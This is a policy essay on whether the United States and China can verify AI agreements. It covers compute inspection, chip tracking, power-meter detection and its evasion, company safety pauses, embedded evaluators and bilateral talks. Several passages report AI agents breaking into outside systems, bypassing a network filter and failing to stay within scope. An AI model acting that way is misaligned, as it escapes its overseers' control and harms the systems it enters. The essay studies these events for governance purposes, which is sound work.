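A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the four checks together are only as good as the worst of them. For the rival that sees a 20% chance of a secret project and attacks if a search leaves that chance above 10%, an empty search is reassuring enough only if it had at least a 56% chance of catching a real project. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at known data centres but only 30% of hidden projects, a cheating state would hide its project. An empty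 search would then lower the rival's estimate only to about 15%, and the rival would still attack, even if inspectors could catch 99% of violations at known data centres.

### Checking the systems a rival knows about

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one model and to test every large model for dangerous skills. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that would let Chinese inspectors check an American company's compliance without seeing its secrets.

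The company first declares what its chips are doing. As the chips run, hardware that both sides have inspected turns the code, data and model into cryptographic commitments, short strings that don't reveal the originals but would be different if anyone changed them. The inspectors keep the strings and later choose some to check. The company sends the matching originals to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard, where computers confirm the match, repeat part of the work and run the agreed tests. The inspectors learn only the results. The company doesn't see the test questions, which matters because a test for skill with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

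Inspectors can work from samples. If 0.1% of a company's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give this calculation in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which describes a gateway that would record commitments for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The owner could watch everything the gateway sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Nobody has yet tested the design as a working device.

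The company also has to show that its chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If a forbidden run would need 5 million, inspectors have to confirm what the chips did for more than 16.6 million of those hours, or 77%. Inspectors can confirm a job by repeating part of it, but they need computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider "a tall order".

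### Looking for systems that nobody declared

Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and they may miss a small site. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. The owner would disclose its sites and the number of chips in each, but no code or data.

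Chips could eventually report their own location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. A quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and must travel both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 km away. This would disclose only the chip's general area, which armed forces might accept more easily than a visit. However, Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on such reports.

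Some proposals would keep inspectors on site permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments accept continuous checks on how declared sites use their chips. It compares these checks to the inspection of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without government inspectors present.

None of this would find undeclared chips. To find those, governments would depend on intelligence agencies and on people who know about a secret project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. His model is an American financial regulator's programme that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection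 of any site in another member state. No member has used that right, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation.

### What exists now

| Method | What inspectors see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Sites and numbers of chips | Possible now, if the owner lets inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What staff are willing to tell them | Possible now, with uncertain results |
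| Confidential computing, a security feature of some current chips | Results of agreed tests | In commercial use, but probably not secure against a major power |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Wiring and network equipment | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Devices that record network traffic | Commitments, without the contents | Perhaps months to a first device, but untested at scale |
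| New security features inside AI chips | Whatever the feature reports | Several years away |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the work done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described hardware methods as "unevenly mature in practice".

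Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. Cameras and regular counts can track chips that don't report their own location. Inspectors who can examine the wiring could also confine chips to groups of, say, 128, without seeing any code. Connections would be fast inside each group and slow between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups.

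*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work an outside power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at full capacity in its declared type of arithmetic, which is possible because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. With the most access the paper considers, which included repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. A meter alone is therefore nearly useless for measuring how much work a chip has done, but it becomes quite informative once inspectors can also check the declared work.

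Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and flagged anything different. His detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, even when he had tried to disguise it, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These are strong results for one chip running a small model, but at that rate 10,000 chips with separate alarms would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The detector can also fail without warning if the original recordings are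 faulty.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which such a meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in 13% of runs watched for a day. In small-scale training, it also raised the computing power needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Verification can therefore help by making cheating take more computing power, even when it doesn't expose every cheat. But nobody has repeated these results in a real data centre.

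Willing partners have now tried the private testing of models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks others could use the method at scale today for commercial models. He does not think it safe for state secrets, because companies did not design confidential computing to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

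### Chips that enforce an agreement

Most of these methods detect a violation after it has happened. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could also prevent one. A flexHEG is a second processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's work, prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from joining a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

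Each government would need to believe the other had not built in a secret weakness. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's study of flexHEGs (2025) suggests that rivals could review an existing design, create a new one together, or use two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip can act. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplicating the security parts might raise those parts' share of the total cost from 5% to 10%. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a bad batch of 1,000.

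Aarne and Petrie also propose using flexHEGs to preserve a balance of power and protect each state's sovereignty. For example, the devices could hold the computing power that the United States and China use for training to an agreed ratio, so that neither country could pull ahead unnoticed. Requiring both governments' consent to change the ratio would address the type shift problem better than a promise could, because a new American president could not drop the limit simply by issuing an order.

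The devices could enforce any ratio, but the governments would still have to choose one. Beijing would have reason to refuse 16:1, roughly today's ratio, and Washington to refuse equal limits. Each country would also give its main rival a veto over changes to the rules that govern its own chips. Baker and colleagues warn that tools that enforce rules as well as check them can concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The balance would hold only if inspectors could show that neither side had a large stock of chips without the devices.

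### Research, later use and intent

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a new idea. Scher reports Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

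He lists 28 measures that could help enforce limits on AI research, including interviews, reviews of training code and permanent auditors inside companies, like the inspectors the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Enforcement is easier while only some tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

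Research progress matters even to an agreement that limits only computing power, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14 months. Their data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. The table uses their estimates to show how quickly a fixed limit would become outdated.

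| Time since the limit was set | Computing power for the same performance, halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 19% | 35% | 55% |
| 2 years | 4% | 13% | 30% |
| 4 years | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9% |

For a time, the United States required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the middle rate of improvement in training efficiency, a developer could match the performance of a model at that threshold two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and would not have to report the new model.

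The same progress makes a small hidden stock of chips more dangerous. Suppose a country's declared chips could train a forbidden model in three months, and its hidden chips have 5% of their computing power. At first, the hidden chips would need five years to train the model, but two years later they would need only seven and a half months. Inspectors could safely ignore a stock of that size when the agreement began, but they would now have to find it.

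These calculations may overstate the problem for small stocks. Scher cites research showing that some of the most important innovations help less in small training runs than in large ones, and developers often need large experiments to learn which ideas work. A limit on large runs would therefore also slow the research that makes the limit less effective. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the halving time would grow from eight months to between 80 and 800 months. He calls the guess speculative, and automated research could keep progress from slowing in proportion to effort.

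Verification also reveals little about what a government will do later. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state that shares AI knowledge or chips must be willing to accept the risk of misuse. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small-scale uses of AI, although some could be dangerous. Even a perfect record of every large training run would not show what a government planned to do with the models. Agreeing to inspection can signal benign intent, but only weakly if a hostile state would also expect to pass.

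### Is partial verification enough?

Optimists argue that imperfect checks can be effective in combination. Suppose each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had only a 30% chance of exposing a secret project. If the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so together they would catch it about 88% of the time, well above the 56% that the rival in the earlier example needs. Harack and colleagues add that governments can bargain over how certain they need to be and how far checks may lag behind the work they cover, which gives them many ways to reach a deal.

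In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By that standard, inspectors can miss a small secret project at first, as long as they find it before it produces a dangerous lead.

Sceptics doubt that the layers would fail independently. A government that can hide a site from foreign spies may also be good at choosing loyal staff, so the whistleblower programme and the intelligence agencies could miss the same project. If all six layers failed together, the chance of detection would be 30%, not 88%. Barnett and Scher point out that rivals can see one another's projects fairly well today only because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips. If that changes, an agreement that was safe when governments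 signed it could become unsafe without anyone breaking it. A deeply suspicious rival may also dismiss a search that finds nothing, as American agencies did with Iraq.

The optimists have the better case for a cap on the largest training runs, because a violation would need many chips and take months, which gives inspectors time to find it. But a few people with a handful of chips could violate a permanent ban on advanced research, so the sceptics are more convincing there. Governments could keep a cap meaningful by agreeing to review it every year or two and lower it as methods improve, but each review would reopen the argument over who gains more.

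## What do AI developers' own commitments tell rival states?

Most tools for verifying an AI agreement are still untested or years away. In the meantime, the most visible acts of restraint have come from companies, which have promised to hold back dangerous models, interrupted their own training and let outside evaluators into their offices. These steps will reassure a rival government only if it thinks they reveal something about the state as well as the company.

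### Why rivals count a company's models as its country's

Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind released in 2016, as evidence of American state power. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao (2025) also measured how strongly they reacted, using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that had followed a similar path before it. Xiao estimates that AlphaGo's release significantly increased the Chinese military's publications on AI, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

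What the Chinese researchers wrote about American power suggests that the increase reflected more than researchers everywhere wanting to try a technique that AlphaGo had shown to work, though the increase alone would not show this. This is good evidence about one event ten years ago, but weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders believe today, because an army's leaders may never read much of what its researchers publish.

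Americans likewise link Chinese developers to the Chinese state. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, covers at least seven Chinese developers and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the armed forces and private business. Some Chinese military writing supports this worry. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that Chinese military experts want to use DeepSeek's models throughout command, intelligence and surveillance systems. Because anyone can download these models, the armed forces would not need DeepSeek's agreement.

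A Chinese analyst could find similar links in the United States. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, previously coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for competing with China in technology, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. A suspicious rival may treat his career as sufficient evidence that the government directs Anthropic, although it does not show this.

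American AI companies can easily make the United States look more dangerous to rival states, but they will struggle to make it look more peaceful. Washington can buy a company's model, or perhaps compel the company to supply it, but the company cannot promise how Washington will behave. Rivals therefore have much less reason to credit the government with a company's good intentions than with its capabilities. Suppose a Chinese official is 95% sure that an American company would never willingly help attack China, but only 40% sure that the American government would refrain from attacking. If the government could get the same capability from a competitor, the company's promise should leave the official's estimate for the government at 40%.

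### Promises to stop, from Seoul to Anthropic

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

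Companies gave up almost nothing by signing. A company would have to make a sacrifice only if one of its models became too dangerous, and the company itself set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. Outsiders could check that a framework existed but had little way to check whether the company followed it. The promise tied a company's hands only weakly, because the main penalty for breaking it was damage to the company's reputation.

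Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy used to include a firmer promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

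The old promise was hard to keep because, in the assurance game, holding back alone is a player's worst outcome. The new condition removes that risk, but if two companies are level and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to pause together. A promise to pause whenever the other company also paused would avoid this problem, but each company would need a way to check that the other had paused.

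The condition looks even worse to the Chinese government. An American company with a large lead over Chinese developers can be cautious and still stay ahead, but it has less reason to pause as they catch up. Its promise is therefore least reliable when the race is closest, which is also when the models in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* predict the most danger.

By June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing that no company could solve the problems of AI development alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and planned to help build systems to make a pause credible. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of development.

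### The pauses of August and September

The companies soon paused some of their work anyway, after accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the training it used to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that some of its models had hacked into three companies during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

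OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

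On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its intended scope.

Pauses are more informative than promises because a company gives something up at once, but the companies that paused in August did not give up much. If an American company is 26 weeks ahead of its Chinese competitors and stops all progress for two weeks while they continue, it will still be 24 weeks ahead. OpenAI stopped only part of its work and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after ending the hold on its largest run.

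The September pause had no fixed end, and shelving a model that was almost ready for sale probably cost OpenAI more. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability could help them raise money. But commercial self-interest could also explain the pause. A company about to sell shares has reason to avoid another break-in, since investors might forgive a late product more easily than a model that attacks its customers.

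### What can a rival learn from a pause?

A pause can be good evidence about a company's attitude to accidents but poor evidence about how its government would use power. Suppose a Chinese official initially thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI is careful about accidents and a 40% chance that the United States would not exploit a decisive lead. A careful company is much more likely than a careless one to pause after losing control of its agents. But a company in a hostile state has nearly as much reason to pause as one in a benign state, because a hostile government also needs AI that obeys it. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

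| What the official wants to know | Chance of a pause if the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Official's belief after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company careful about accidents? | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| Would the United States refrain from exploiting a lead? | 90% | 80% | 43% |

A pause can still make cooperation easier by convincing rivals that the danger is real. Chinese officials may suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to slow China down, but they have less reason to think so when American companies slow themselves down. In the assurance game, the confidence a state needed in its rival's restraint fell from 67% to 40% if it expected accidents to lower both sides' payoffs from any race by 2. An official who was 43% confident of American restraint would therefore hold back if the pauses convinced him that racing was this dangerous, even though they had barely changed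 his opinion of American intentions.

This works only if the official also thinks the American government might hold back, which President Trump has given him reason to doubt. In September, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A rival that sees companies slowing down while their president objects may conclude that the caution will end once the government gets involved.

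Pauses also reveal capability. Other governments learned from the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI had a newer model than the public one and had trouble controlling it, but they could not test the model to find out how much better it was. A Chinese official could treat this as a reason either to slow down or to hurry before OpenAI fixed the problem.

Withholding a model can also hide a lead. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing AI but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. If American companies kept every new model private for three months and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would appear to shrink by about three months in tests of released models, while the real lead stayed the same. Other governments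 that understood this would trust the public tests less. To reassure them, a company that announces a pause would have to show whether it has stopped research, training or only sales.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to check such claims in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Independent evaluators would work permanently inside each leading AI company, with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks and called this arrangement the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He then proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that the United States seek cooperation with China.

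Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to giving this access without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was a great idea and that "we will do the same". A company gives up far less by letting evaluators in than by pausing, since competitors gain little unless the evaluators leak its secrets. That helps to explain why this commitment spread when the promise to pause did not.

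On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company explained that it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could see more of it and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

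Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Can they publish freely? | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | No, Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More internal information | Yes, apart from redactions they can challenge | None named |
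| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Yes, on similar terms to the second tier | METR |

Negotiations over these terms were difficult. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose what evaluators could not see.

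SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not do the job. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of their employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, and also argues that METR has too few people for the task and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw.

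The October terms address part of this criticism by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but it would have to do so publicly, and people would ask what the evaluators had found. The Seoul commitments carried no such penalty. The first months still disappointed some supporters. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* called the original commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but judged that they had not fully held up in practice. He thinks the companies are doing something useful but not giving the full access they promised, largely to protect their intellectual property.

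Even with full access, embedded evaluators could do little to reassure a foreign government about its main concern, which is what the US government will do with AI systems that work. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models off limits. The ban on customer data would presumably cover what the US armed forces ask its models to do, if they are customers. METR might therefore discover that an agent had escaped its test environment but not that an official had used the same model to plan an attack. Evaluators can still reassure a rival that a company is controlling its systems, provided that the rival trusts an American non-profit.

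### A letter, an accord and a briefing

The companies and their staff also made public appeals, which are weaker evidence than a pause. An employee who signs an open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" may lose some goodwill at work, but the letter does not bind the company and gives a rival nothing to inspect. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei took the argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September and warned that AI could endanger everyone. China has a permanent seat there, so the warning reached its diplomats directly. It was still weak evidence of their intent, because executives who want to look responsible, or to make their products sound powerful before selling shares, would give much the same speech.

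On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators and assign oversight to a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

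The accord carries slightly more weight than separate company promises, because six companies made it together and the president put his name to it. A company that refused auditors would now stand out. But a Chinese official could see the accord as confirmation that the companies and the White House work together. The commitments concern how companies manage their own models, so they give other countries no assurance about how the United States would use those models.

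Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October. By November, Amodei wanted Congress to go beyond voluntary measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and govern the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise its actions over time.

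A law would make the commitments harder to abandon when competition intensifies. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that rules alone would be enough, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a framework to comply with a Californian law but treats a separate policy as its own. A foreign government would find it even harder than an American regulator to tell such paperwork from real restraint.

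### How Beijing answered

Chinese officials responded to the part of Amodei's September essay that concerned China. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Asked about the essay on 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of measures to contain China.

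These replies are cheap talk too. China would object to export controls whether or not its officials privately found the companies' caution reassuring, and Guo was answering a question about the essay, not about the pauses. So his words are better evidence of what China wants other countries to hear than of what its officials believe.

The complaint still has a logical basis. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China. American companies then slow down by two months for safety, while tighter export controls slow Chinese companies by three. Everyone may be safer from accidents, but the American lead has grown to eight months.

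Amodei thinks export controls help make a slowdown possible. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wanted to combine safety cooperation with the controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument helps to persuade American officials that slowing down is safe, but Chinese officials can infer from it that American caution depends on keeping China behind. To reassure both, a company would have to find another reason for Americans to accept the risk of slowing down.

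One Chinese response shows that the companies' commitments do not address what Beijing fears. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the senior security official Chen Yixin published an essay accusing "certain nations", which The Korea Times takes to mean the United States, of using their advantages in AI to obstruct other countries' innovation. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. The pauses and evaluators are meant to stop AI from acting against its developer's wishes, but Chen was describing AI that does what a hostile government wants.

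Amodei could at least make his position on a joint slowdown clearer. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, including China. Amodei would risk little by answering, and his answer would not bind the US government. But Chinese officials would learn whether he objects to a pause only because China might keep going, or would want to continue even if China stopped.

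## Have the United States and China reassured each other about AI?

Companies cannot promise how their governments will use AI, so the United States and China need that reassurance from each other. Xi Jinping has discussed AI with two American presidents since 2023. Those meetings have produced two promises about weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Over the same period, the United States has kept tightening its controls on the chips that China can use.

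### Geneva and Lima

Xi met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel for AI, and the two sides agreed to begin talks in Switzerland the following year. The Americans sent a large delegation to Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

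Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". They had reason to be suspicious, because a country that was ahead in AI would propose limits whether it sincerely feared accidents or wanted to keep its rival behind. The United States had also been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022, which made the second motive easier to believe.

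American officials were also suspicious. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it is not interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions as a result. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity talks under President Obama, which Washington now believes left American companies worse off.

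The two countries may have different goals. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS says that the United States is focused on AGI, while China wants to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. If Kennedy is right, a limit on AGI would be a large sacrifice for the United States and a very small one for China. If Remler is right, it would stop China from catching up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that many Americans find China's lack of interest in AGI so hard to believe that they wonder whether it is hiding an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere". China would struggle to disprove this, just as Iraq struggled to prove that it had no weapons programmes.

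Despite the failure in Geneva, Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Sullivan and others describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the American summary of the meeting, however, the two leaders affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. That would still allow AI to analyse radar warnings or recommend targets.

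Either version is weak evidence of benign intent, because a hostile government also wants its own people to decide when to use its nuclear weapons. If 98% of benign states and 95% of hostile ones would make this promise, a rival that was 40% confident that the other state was benign would become 41% confident after hearing it. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command to see whether it has kept the promise, and keeping it does not change which country is stronger. The promise was mainly valuable as a precedent, and Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal".

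### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it was not particularly interested. That changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could break into government databases and banks. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both governments led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May.

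Mythos was a shared danger, which gave Beijing a reason to want safety talks, but it also demonstrated American strength, which gave Beijing another reason to fear falling further behind. Remler says the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they may never catch up. In Washington, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw almost no support among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything.

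At the May summit, the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. They did agree on a phrase for their whole relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit called for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability, with Washington publicising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

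Analysts disagreed about what China wanted from the summit. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a hopeful assessment that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Even if CSIS is right, the summit revealed little about Chinese intent, because a China that wanted only to develop in peace would have had the same aims.

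### One September agreement, two descriptions

News that the two governments would hold AI talks in September did not reassure everyone. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. A White House memo in April had accused Chinese actors of similar conduct, but had not accused Beijing of endorsing it. China called the September accusation groundless.

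On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry, reports that the two sides also held their first AI dialogue during this round of trade talks. Trump and Xi endorsed both the notification system and the dialogue at their summit in Washington a few days later.

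Each government published its own summary. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
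| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |

The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". Otherwise the two accounts match closely, which suggests that the governments understood the commitment in the same way. But the commitment was small. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

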